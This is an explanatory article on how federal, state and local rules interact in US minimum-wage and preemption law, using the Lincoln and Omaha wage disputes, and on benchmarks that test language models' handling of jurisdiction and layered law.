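# Evaluating language models on layered law: which rule governs when federal, state and local rules meet

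## Federal, state and local law, and when the higher rule displaces the lower

In most countries, more than one level of government makes law, and laws from several levels can apply to the same act. An employer in Lincoln, Nebraska, is subject to a federal wage statute, a state wage statute and, on paper since May 2026, a city wage ordinance. Each sets a different minimum wage. Which one the employer must pay depends on another body of law, which determines when a rule made at one level displaces a rule made at another.

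Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now get questions of this kind from the public and from lawyers. Evaluating a model on layered law means asking it such questions and comparing its answers with reference answers prepared beforehand. No published set of test questions covers the whole task. Writing one is hard because the simple rule that the higher government wins gives the wrong answer in many ordinary cases.

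### The three layers and the Supremacy Clause

Three layers of government make law in the United States. Congress and the federal agencies make law for the whole country, but only within the powers that the Constitution lists. The fifty states hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The Census Bureau's 2022 count found about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships below the states.

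The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their state's constitution or statutes conflict with it. Courts have built the doctrine of preemption on that clause. Under this doctrine, federal law displaces state or local law, depriving it of effect. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where Congress says explicitly that federal law displaces other law, and implied preemption, where courts infer this from the federal law's structure and purpose. Implied preemption divides into field and conflict preemption.

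The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, a standard example of express preemption, forbids states to enforce any law relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. State attorneys general later drew up guidelines for honest fare advertising, and Texas threatened to sue airlines that ignored them. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act barred such suits. The dispute in such cases is over how broadly to read a phrase like "relating to". Adkins and colleagues point out that the Court has given certain phrases a meaning that carries over from one statute to another.

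Courts can infer field preemption even without an express statement in the statute. They do so where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In 2010 Arizona made it a state crime for noncitizens to fail to carry the registration papers that federal law already required them to carry. People could easily obey both laws, but the Supreme Court struck down the Arizona provision in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) because federal law occupied the whole field of noncitizen registration.

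Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both rules or when the lower rule obstructs the purpose of the higher one. The Court reads "impossible" loosely, as *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) shows. New Hampshire law made a drug company liable for selling an unreasonably dangerous painkiller, while federal law forbade the company, as a maker of generics, to change either the drug or its label. The company could have obeyed both laws by leaving the market, but the Court held that this option did not count and that federal law preempted the state claim. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned obstruction. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint so that airbags would come in gradually. A state-law claim that a 1987 Honda was defective because it lacked an airbag would have taken that choice away, and the Court held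 it preempted.

Courts cannot apply any of these tests mechanically, because each depends on what Congress intended. The Supreme Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but not always. Adkins and colleagues list seven decisions in which it found or upheld preemption without mentioning this presumption. Since a 2016 decision, the federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the presumption still applies to express preemption clauses. Anyone who writes a reference answer for a preemption question therefore has to know whether a court has settled that point.

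### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A stricter lower rule does not necessarily give way to the higher one. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules certified Florida avocados as mature by picking date, size and weight, while California barred avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Some avocados met the federal standard but not California's. The Supreme Court found no preemption, because growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree a little longer. The federal standard was a floor, a minimum that lower levels of government may exceed.

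Congress can also set a ceiling, a maximum that states may not exceed. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. When California banned the slaughter of pigs that could not walk, which federal inspectors allowed in some circumstances, the Court unanimously held the ban preempted in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). As with the avocados, California had the stricter rule and a business could have obeyed both, but the result differed because of the words Congress had chosen.

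The federal minimum wage is expressly a floor. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires most employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour, a figure unchanged since 2009. Its savings clause, a provision in a higher law that preserves certain lower rules, states that the act does not excuse an employer from obeying a state law or municipal ordinance with a higher minimum wage. Most states now require more than $7.25, and in those states the higher minimum applies.

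Savings clauses need to be read as carefully as preemption clauses. The statute in *Geier* also had a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Court held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied. A clause can also leave unclear whose rules it preserves. A federal law on trucking preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State", and tow-truck operators in Columbus, Ohio, argued that this did not cover cities. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a state could delegate the preserved authority to its municipalities. The wage statute avoids that argument by naming municipal ordinances, but it protects them only against federal law, so a state may still override them.

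### States and their cities

Alabama displaced a local minimum wage in 2016. The state has no minimum wage, so the federal $7.25 applies there. Birmingham's council had voted in 2015 to raise the city's minimum in stages, and in February 2016 it brought forward the full increase, to $10.10. In the same week the governor signed an act that reserved wages and employment benefits to the state legislature and voided every local rule on them, so Birmingham's minimum went back to $7.25. Workers sued, alleging racial discrimination, but in 2019 the federal appeals court in Atlanta dismissed the case because the workers lacked standing against the officials they had sued. Someone who looked for the highest rate on the books, or checked only whether federal law allowed the city to go higher, would have got the wrong answer.

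A state's power over its cities comes from the state's own constitution, so the Supremacy Clause plays no part in a dispute between them. In the usual American view, the legislature creates municipalities and controls what powers they have. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, writes in *Lawfulness of Local Minimum Wage Proposal* (Nebraska Department of Justice, 2026) that a municipality by default has the powers the legislature expressly grants, those that such a grant implies, and those indispensable to the municipality's purposes. Many states soften this default with home rule, which lets a city govern local affairs without first asking the legislature. A city usually acquires home rule by adopting a charter, a kind of municipal constitution.

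Home rule determines whether a city may act, but in most states it does not determine whether a state statute displaces the city's rule. To decide that, Nebraska's courts first ask whether the ordinance is inconsistent with state law, using the categories of express, field and conflict preemption from federal cases. If it is inconsistent, they ask whether the subject is of statewide or only municipal concern. The statute prevails on statewide matters and the city's charter on municipal ones.

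### The dispute over Lincoln's minimum wage

Lincoln has put both questions before a court. In 2022 Nebraska's voters approved a ballot measure that raised the state minimum wage to $15 by 2026 and tied later increases to inflation. In February 2026 a new state law replaced the inflation formula with a fixed 1.75 percent a year. It also let employers pay $13.50 to 14- and 15-year-olds, and to workers aged 16 to 19 during a 90-day training period. A Lincoln councilman then proposed an ordinance to keep the inflation formula in the city and require the full rate "without regard to the age of the employee".

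Hilgers published his opinion on 7 May, at the request of two state senators, and concluded that the city had no power to do this. Four days later the council passed the ordinance by six votes to one. Brodey Weber, who voted for it, called the opinion advisory and not binding, according to Nebraska Public Media's *'The will of the voters matters'* (2026). He was right, because an attorney general's opinion is a lawyer's view and only a court can void the ordinance.

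The opinion is still the fullest statement of the case against the city. Hilgers conceded that the state's wage act contains no express preemption, but argued that it occupies the field because it covers a general rate, exemptions, special rates, posting duties and enforcement. He compared it with a fair-employment statute that had displaced an Omaha ordinance in 1978. He was more cautious about whether the ordinance conflicts with state law. Nebraska's courts have held that a local rule does not conflict with state law merely because it is stricter, though a city may not forbid what the legislature has expressly authorized. Hilgers saw a plain conflict over the youth wage, because the new state law provides that an employer "may pay" it and the ordinance forbids it. For adults, the statute provides only that employers "shall pay" a minimum wage, and he called it an open question whether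 that authorizes an employer to pay the minimum and no more.

The Nebraska Department of Justice also had to deal with a savings clause. The wage act preserves minimum wage standards more favorable to employees under "any other law of this state", but only those in effect on 23 October 1967. Hilgers read this as no help to an ordinance of 2026, and doubted that a city's ordinance was a law "of" the state in the first place. The date alone seems enough to defeat the clause. The weaker part of the opinion is the field argument, on which the case against the adult rate mostly rests. It depends on inferring what the legislature meant. Hilgers thought no new legislation necessary, though he noted in a footnote that an express clause would remove "any lingering doubt". Courts in other states have split. Kentucky's highest court struck down Louisville's higher minimum wage in 2016, and Missouri's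 upheld that of St. Louis in 2017, each relying on the wording of its own state's laws. (Missouri's legislature then overrode the St. Louis ordinance within months.)

The state sued in June. In its complaint, the Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) warned that a patchwork of local wages would affect labor markets and prices across Nebraska. The city replied that an employer who pays the city's wage also complies with the state's, as Nebraska Public Media reported in *City of Lincoln attorney's office submits brief backing minimum wage ordinance* (2026). It also argued that the old Omaha cases concerned a different kind of charter. The city treats the wage the legislature enacted as a floor, while the state treats it as a balance between workers and businesses that no council may raise or lower.

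Judge Lori Maret of the Lancaster County District Court blocked the ordinance on 17 July, the day before it was due to take effect, while the case proceeds. She thought the matter was likely of statewide concern but did not rule on the merits, according to Salinas (2026), in *Lancaster district judge grants injunction in state lawsuit against Lincoln's minimum wage ordinance*. She also refused to extend the order to similar ordinances. Omaha had just passed one, and the state sued that city on 18 August, as Wendling (2026) reported in *Nebraska AG sues City of Omaha over minimum wage ordinance*. A Douglas County judge let Omaha's minimum wage stand for adults but blocked it for young workers, according to Anderson (2026), in *Douglas County judge's ruling allows Omaha minimum wage for adults*, published on 28 September. This split matches Hilgers's own analysis of conflict, in which he was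 confident about the youth rate and unsure about the adult one.

The Lincoln injunction was still in force on 25 September, when *Nebraska Minimum Wage Set to Rise to $15.26 in 2027* (Adcox, 2026) gave the figures for the coming year. The state formula raises the $15 minimum by 1.75 percent, to $15.26. The ordinance would raise it by the inflation rate of 3.6 percent, to $15.54, and round that up to $15.55. A Lincoln worker's legal minimum for 2027 therefore depends on a lawsuit, and a reference answer written in June 2026 could have been out of date by August.

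### Where the lower layer prevails

In Nebraska, a city charter can prevail over a state statute on a purely municipal matter. California's constitution has a stronger version of this rule. A city with its own charter may legislate on "municipal affairs", and its rules on those affairs supersede inconsistent state law.

The leading modern case is *State Building and Construction Trades Council v. City of Vista* (2012). California requires contractors on public works to pay the prevailing wage, which is roughly the local going rate for the trade and usually well above the minimum wage. Vista adopted a charter in 2007, partly to escape this cost, and then contracted for two fire stations without the requirement. The unions sued. The California Supreme Court asked whether the city was regulating a municipal affair, whether its rule actually conflicted with the state's, whether the state law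 addressed a statewide concern, and whether that law was reasonably related to the concern and no more intrusive than necessary. The court ruled for Vista by five votes to two. It held that what a charter city pays for building work out of its own funds is a municipal affair, and that the state had shown no statewide concern sufficient to override it.

Vista's rule gave workers less than the state's did, but it prevailed because the state's rule did not outrank the city's on this subject. The exception is narrow. In *Marquez v. City of Long Beach* (2019), a California appeals court held that a charter city could not pay its own employees less than the state minimum wage, since the minimum wage is a statewide concern. The legislature also responded to Vista's victory in 2013 with a law that denies state construction money to charter cities that exempt their contractors from the prevailing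 wage, and the courts have upheld it.

### Three maxims and two other hierarchies

Lawyers in many countries summarize the ordering of rules in three Latin maxims. *Lex superior* gives precedence to the rule of the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the later rule, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one. All three apply in Nebraska. The law of 2026 replaced the voters' formula of 2022 because it came later and had the same rank. It passed with 33 of 49 votes, the minimum for the two-thirds majority required by Nebraska's constitution to change a law made by initiative. The youth wage is an exception to the general wage because it is more specific. The state relies on its higher rank against the city of Lincoln.

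The maxims can conflict. Lincoln's ordinance is both later and narrower than the state law, so two of the three would favor the city. Rank ordinarily comes first, and the other two are used to choose between rules of equal rank. But in Vista's case the court could not resolve the conflict even by rank until it had decided which government had authority over the subject.

Some of the research on models and ranked rules uses the law of China or Italy. China is a unitary state whose Legislation Law ranks the constitution first, followed by the statutes of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, the administrative regulations of the State Council (the central government), and the regulations of provincial and city congresses. Ministries and local governments issue lower-level rules. The ranking is incomplete, because a ministry's rule and a local congress's regulation have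 no fixed order. A conflict between them goes to the State Council, which must refer it to the Standing Committee if it favors the ministry. Special economic zones may depart from national law in some matters.

In Italy, the constitution ranks above statutes, and statutes rank above government regulations. European Union law binds both the national and regional legislatures. Since 2001, the constitution has divided subjects between the state and the twenty regions. The national parliament legislates on some subjects and the regions on others, while on a third group parliament sets the principles and the regions fill in the detail. A national statute therefore does not outrank a regional one just because it is national. The Constitutional Court asks which legislature had power over the subject, much as California's courts do with charter cities.

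### The steps of the task

Suppose the owner of a ten-employee café in Lincoln wants to know what the café must pay a 15-year-old and an adult in January 2027. A full answer takes five steps.

1. Work out whose law applies. The café has to lie within the city limits for the ordinance to matter at all, and the ordinance reaches only employers with at least four employees.
2. Find the rule of each layer, as it stands on the date in question. The general federal minimum is $7.25. The state's is $15.26, or $13.50 for the 15-year-old. The city's is $15.55 for both.
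3. Decide whether the rules conflict. The federal floor conflicts with neither of the others. For the 15-year-old the state permits a wage that the city forbids, which is a conflict in the state's view and, in the city's, merely a stricter rule on top of a floor.
4. Decide which rule prevails. In Lincoln the injunction supplies a provisional answer, in favor of the state.
5. Tell the person what to do. While the injunction holds, the café must pay the adult at least $15.26 and may pay the 15-year-old $13.50. If it pays both $15.55 it complies with all three laws, whoever wins.

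A model that always applied the highest layer of law would answer $7.25, and one that always applied the best rate for the worker would answer $15.55. A model with no information about the ordinance would skip the third and fourth steps, apply the state statute and still get both figures right.

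## Working out whose law applies

The question about the café in Lincoln included a city, but someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage may not mention a place. The model must then ask for one, assume one or answer in general terms.

Finding the applicable law can mean choosing between the laws of equal governments, such as two states, or identifying every layer of law that applies. A test of one skill tells us little about the other. If one Nebraskan injures another on a Kansas road, a court picks one state's law for each disputed issue, which lawyers call choice of law. An employer in Lincoln, Nebraska, is subject to federal, state and city law at once, and preemption comes up only if they clash. If a model picks the wrong state's law, its answer does not apply to the person asking. It can also state a rule that does apply and still get the wage wrong because it missed another layer.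 Most of the published evidence concerns choice of law.

### When the user names no place

In the June 2026 audit *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules with no hint of a country, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They put each prompt to seven models in English and in Chinese, once without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, given before the user's question) and once with each of two different ones. Four models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labeled all 2,520 answers by the country whose institutions they described. A second coder relabeled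 150 of them and agreed on 83 percent.

With no system prompt, the American models assumed the United States in 29 percent of their answers to English prompts and China in 43 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. The Chinese models assumed China in 62 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts, but in English they usually compared countries. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give "only one answer", 74.5 percent of the English answers across all seven models described American rules, and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers described China's. The language of the question shifted the assumed country in the same direction in every model, though by different amounts. GPT-5.4 assumed the United States in a quarter of its English answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in just over half. Neither GPT-5.4 nor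 Claude Haiku 4.5 ever assumed the United States when the prompt was in Chinese.

The language of a prompt gives a model some basis for guessing where the user lives. The prompts used the simplified characters of mainland China, which point to a country more strongly than English does. But an immigrant who writes in Chinese about American unemployment insurance needs the American rules, and is less likely than most to notice that the answer describes another country's system. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or say at the outset which country it is assuming. They did not label clarifying questions separately, so the audit cannot show how often models already ask. The prompts were also bare noun phrases, while someone with a real problem would probably write more and might mention dollars or an agency.

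The audit's main limit for layered law is that its labels identify only the country. It would label an answer "US" whether the answer gave $7.25 as the American minimum wage or listed the higher state and city rates. An answer to someone in Lincoln could therefore leave out state and local law without the audit detecting the omission.

### Matching each conclusion to its legal system

A model that knows which place's law applies must still avoid confusing it with the law of other places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with reference answers), tests this for China, California and Germany. The researchers picked 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law that all three systems must address, and wrote seven sets of facts for each issue without naming a country. They had a language model draft questions from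 these 385 sets of facts, and 6,149 questions remained after checks.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. German law similarly requires the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. Under California law, the contract stands unless the minor chooses to get out of it. Small changes in the facts can alter the result. In Germany, for instance, the purchase is valid from the start if the minor has paid for it in full with pocket money. Yang and colleagues therefore had to specify the facts precisely enough that only one answer was defensible.

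CrossLex has three tasks. In the simplest, the question names one legal system and the model picks the right conclusion for it. In the joint task, each option is a set of three conclusions, one per system, and the model picks the correct set. In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and must assign one to China, one to California and one to Germany. An answer counts as fully right only if all three assignments are right. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. These models had no search tool or extra training.

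| Model | One named system | Correct package | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Part of the drop comes from the format. Suppose a model can reliably identify only California's rule, which lets the minor decide. In the joint task, it can eliminate every package that gives California a different rule, which may leave just one. In the matching task, it can assign one of the three conclusions correctly and still swap the Chinese and German ones.

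Yang and colleagues attribute the whole difference to a "binding gap", meaning that models recognize the right conclusions but fail to match them to the right legal systems. This explanation is doubtful for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both were almost perfect when a question named one system, and a model could do the matching task by answering three such questions in turn. Their citations are another reason for doubt. CrossLex also asks for the legal sources behind each answer and scores them by F1, which combines the share of cited sources that are right with the share of right sources that the model cited. Calculations from the published averages show that GPT-5.6's citations scored about 37 out of 100 when its matching was right and about 5 when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 53 and 5. A model that had only swapped Germany and China would still have cited mostly relevant statutes,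 as Claude Opus 4.8 did, scoring 52 when its matching was right and 48 when it was wrong.

More likely, GPT-5.6 and Gemini often returned nothing the scoring program could use, perhaps because an answer was cut short or in the wrong format. The way Yang and colleagues selected the questions supports this explanation. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had independently agreed on its answer and its sources. It would be strange if the successors of two of those models could no longer do more than half of the matching.

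The gap looks real in the other models. Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Llama cited about as well when their matching was wrong as when it was right, as a model would if it knew the rules but confused which jurisdiction each belonged to. The confusion also extended to the law of a developer's home country. Qwen3.7-Max, which comes from a Chinese company, matched the Chinese conclusion correctly in 80 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent for the German one.

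Selecting questions by consensus also removed those on which strong models disagree. High scores on the first two tasks are therefore partly a result of the selection, even though two legally trained reviewers checked every remaining question. CrossLex treats California as a single legal system, on the same level as two countries, and none of its three tasks requires a model to distinguish California's rule from a federal or city rule on the same matter.

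### A car accident, 61 judges and GPT-5

When a case has links to two states, a court needs a rule for choosing between their laws, and that rule varies by state. Wyoming keeps the older rule, which applies the law of the place where the injury happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the issue, which the court determines by weighing factors such as where the parties live and where their relationship is centered.

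Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes and realistic materials to decide a fictitious car accident case. They randomly varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas to people from Nebraska or in Nebraska to people from Kansas, and whether the file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. The choice between Kansas and Nebraska law mattered for damages because only one of the two states capped them.

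In this experiment, following the law meant choosing the state indicated by a plain reading of the court's own rule. That is the state of the accident for a Wyoming court, and the state where both parties live for a South Dakota court, since that state has the greater interest in how much one of its residents recovers from another. The judges often chose a different state from the one the rule indicated. Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no sign that sympathy affected them.

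In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models followed the law in every run, wherever the court sat. The paper prints a sample of GPT-5's reasoning for a federal court in South Dakota. Under *Klaxon*, a 1941 Supreme Court decision, such a court must use South Dakota's rule for choosing between states' laws, so a model that assumed federal courts always apply federal law would have gone wrong at the first step. GPT-5 cited *Klaxon*, applied the "most significant relationship" test, and chose Nebraska law because both parties lived there.

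Whether the judges did worse is debatable. Posner and Saran point out that a departure from the plain reading is not necessarily lawless. The South Dakota test is a standard, which deliberately leaves room for judgment, so a judge who weighs its factors differently may be using the discretion it grants. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that the models' perfect consistency may be a weakness. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In another of his experiments, an appeal in a war crimes case, judges leaned slightly toward a sympathetic defendant, unlike the models.

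This defense fits the car accident less well. Wyoming's rule leaves judges little discretion, and sympathy did not sway the judges in the experiment. Spamann and Klerman (2023) wrote in a summary for a law blog that those who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, as if they were in Wyoming, which looks more like habit than equity. Some of the judges also made plain errors of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The defense may fit their damages awards better. In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. A judge could do that after concluding that caps are unjust, but the experiment cannot show that any of them did.

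GPT-5's answer gives what the doctrine requires. A client deciding whether to settle also wants to know what a judge is likely to do, and on this evidence that is harder to predict than what the doctrine requires.

The experiment is also narrow. It used one case with a few details changed, supplied the facts in the file, and involved only two states' laws. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021, so the case may have been in GPT-5's training data. The experiment shows that a strong model can apply a choice-of-law rule correctly when it is given the facts and the court. The audit by Wang and Suresh concerns what models do when they aren't told the place.

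### Which body of law governs: the LegalBench tasks

LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks that Guha and colleagues published in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of models on American law. A few of its tasks involve deciding which body of law governs. In one, the model reads a description of a contract and decides whether it falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for sales of goods that the states have enacted, or under the judge-made common law, which covers services and land. Both are the law of the same state, so the model doesn't have to choose between layers. In another task, the model reads a contract clause and decides whether it specifies which state's or country's law governs the agreement. The model can do this without knowing whether a court would honor the clause.

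Six other tasks concern diversity jurisdiction, the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. The model is given the parties' home states and the sums claimed, and has to work out whether the case qualifies. These tasks come closest to testing how the layers relate, but they cover only whether a federal court may hear a case, not whether it will apply federal or state law. In the car accident case, for example, a federal court had to choose a state's law. A model could get all six tasks right and still wrongly answer that federal courts apply only federal law.

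A model's overall LegalBench score would hardly reveal problems in this area. If the model scored zero on all eight tasks, its average over the 162 would fall by only five points. Yang and colleagues also note that LegalBench does not compare legal systems, so it has no equivalent of their matching task.

### Research questions that span jurisdictions

Lawyers' research questions sometimes involve several jurisdictions at once. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, includes a legal research study that put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the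 score, the sources cited for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 percent.

Fourteen of the questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these questions averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose score did not fall. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so the versions tested are now well over a year old.

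Fourteen questions is a small sample, and the published results do not show how widely scores varied from one question to the next. Suppose the standard deviation was 30 points, which is plausible if some answers earn almost nothing and others full marks. The standard error would then be about 8 points for the average of the 14 questions and about 2 for the average of the other 185 or so. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of a little over 8, and so a 95 percent margin of roughly 16 points either way. For a single product, a measured drop of 14 points would be compatible with no real drop or with one of 30. Likewise, ChatGPT could have had a real drop of 14 points that did not appear in its scores on these questions. With a standard deviation of 20, the margin would shrink to about 11 points, and a drop of 14 would exceed it. Averaging over the participants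 helps less than one might expect, because they all answered the same 14 questions and a few hard ones could lower all their scores.

One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, which called for a search of all fifty states' laws. Counsel Stack timed out. A zero on that question alone would lower a product's average over the 14 questions by more than five points, even though a timeout has nothing to do with legal judgment. Alexi summarized a secondary source instead of looking up the statutes. The reference answer was Colorado, Maryland and New York "as of March 2025", but Colorado's program ended on 1 July, just before the products answered. ChatGPT named two states whose laws were still in force, and the graders had to allow for the change.

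The study hardly tested the choice of jurisdiction, because the prompts specified which one to search. A question on California securities law, for example, ended with "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI added these instructions because some of the specialist products let users filter by jurisdiction, and acknowledged that this left part of the products' ability untested. The published results also don't separate questions that combine federal and state law from questions that compare states, so they don't show whether layered law caused the drop.

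The instructions for two questions named the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI corrected one question and reran it, but found the error in the other too late and excluded that question from the scores. Three of the four AI products and the lawyers had identified the error in the excluded question and applied the law of the correct jurisdiction.

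## Knowing and finding the rules of each layer

To answer the café owner's question about wages in Lincoln, Nebraska, a language model needs a federal statute, a state statute and a city ordinance. It may have learned them in training. If not, a program can search a collection of laws and give the model the passages it finds, a method called retrieval. If the model has not obtained the ordinance either way, it cannot identify a conflict between the ordinance and the statutes or determine which rule governs.

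### The same problem in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and rewrote each in two or three sentences with no hint of location. In one, a landlord has kept a former tenant's deposit for 45 days. The researchers set each scenario in all three cities and gave every version to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind the popular chatbots of late 2024. Each model had to answer, cite the exact provision behind its answer and summarize that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries.

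The models' summaries did not match the cited law in 45 percent of cases for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. These figures include small slips, such as citing the wrong paragraph of California's deposit statute for its 21-day deadline. Serious errors alone occurred in 24, 37 and 46 percent of cases, respectively. When the models erred, they usually cited a real law but misstated what it provided or cited a provision it did not contain. They hardly ever invented a law.

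The models could also answer that no written law applied, and the researchers never counted that answer as an error. Gemini gave it in 75 of its 300 cases, and the other two models gave it in 11 of their combined 600. Among the answers that did cite a law, Gemini was wrong 71 percent of the time and the others about 55 percent. A test of layered law would have to count "no law applies" as an error when a local rule applies, because a model that had never seen the rule would give that answer.

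The Sydney results give some evidence of a difference between layers. Answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal statute, were wrong 39 percent of the time, while those that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state statute, were wrong all 32 times. Curran and colleagues suggest that models have fewer web pages to learn from when a jurisdiction is smaller. Part of the gap comes from the subject, since housing produced the most errors in all three cities, so it is fairer to compare the same subject across cities. On employment, which is mostly federal in Australia, the models erred about as often for Sydney as for Los Angeles (41 and 43 percent). On housing, which is largely state law in both places, they erred in 79 percent of cases for Sydney and 55 percent for Los Angeles. These results fit the explanation based on size. Family law fits less well, because it is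 mostly federal in Australia and the models still erred more often for Sydney than for Los Angeles (56 and 43 percent).

The study named cities so that local rules could apply, but the error rates depend only on whether each summary matched the provision cited. The lawyers also checked that each answer addressed the question and that the summary supported the answer, but they did not judge whether the answer was correct. For example, Los Angeles has its own minimum wage and rent control, but an answer that summarized California's statute correctly and overlooked a stricter city ordinance would have passed.

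Curran and colleagues put every question to each model ten times and judged the most frequent answer. The models erred less often when more of the ten answers were identical word for word, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The published significance levels suggest that this correlation is between ten averages, one for each possible number of identical answers. It is therefore weak evidence of how reliably repetition would flag a single wrong answer. If a model missed the city's rule and gave the state's rule all ten times, its answer would look certain.

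Prominence also mattered in earlier work on court decisions. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models, the newest from 2023, direct questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Error rates ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT 4 to 88 percent for Llama 2, and the models made more errors about lower court cases than about Supreme Court cases. The study covered only the federal layer, and its models are long out of date.

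Newer models' high CrossLex scores on single legal systems suggest that they have much more legal knowledge than older models. But strong models already agreed on the answers to those questions, and the smallest jurisdiction tested was California, with 39 million people.

### Eviction law, state by state

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) presents Housing Statute QA, the most detailed test for state law. It is built from a database of eviction laws kept by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The test has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state law as of 2021, each paired with the statutes that answer it, which legally trained researchers found by hand. A program has to find those statutes among 1.8 million passages.

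Ordinary search did poorly because the questions and the statutes share few words. BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, put at least one supporting statute among its first ten results for 41 percent of the questions. E5-large-v2, which compares meanings, did so for 51 percent. Zheng and colleagues made both searches easier by restricting them to the law of the right state.

The collection also holds only state statutes. On 1 January 2021, the date the questions refer to, a federal public health order halted many evictions for unpaid rent across the country. A tenant who asked about eviction that day needed to know about the order as much as the state's statute, but the benchmark does not test for it.

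Retrieved passages raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by 23.5 percentage points, to 71.7 percent. When the researchers instead gave it a passage in which the older GPT-3.5 had set out from memory what rules were likely to apply, it reached 68.5 percent. Most of the gain therefore did not require the actual statute. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether GPT-3.5 remembered the particular state's rule or supplied general ideas about landlords and tenants that hold in most states.

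### A measure on which ignorance scores 0.5

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, November 2026) introduced a measure that does separate them. It uses the same housing questions, each of which is repeated in the database for many jurisdictions. The data cover 48 jurisdictions (46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico).

Suppose the right answer to one question is yes in 40 jurisdictions and no in 8. A model that always answers yes is right 83 percent of the time without knowing any state's law. Heimann and Jacob instead record the probability that the model gives to "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, for each jurisdiction. They then pair every yes jurisdiction with every no jurisdiction, which makes 320 pairs here. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the yes jurisdiction,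 with a tie counting as half:

score = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

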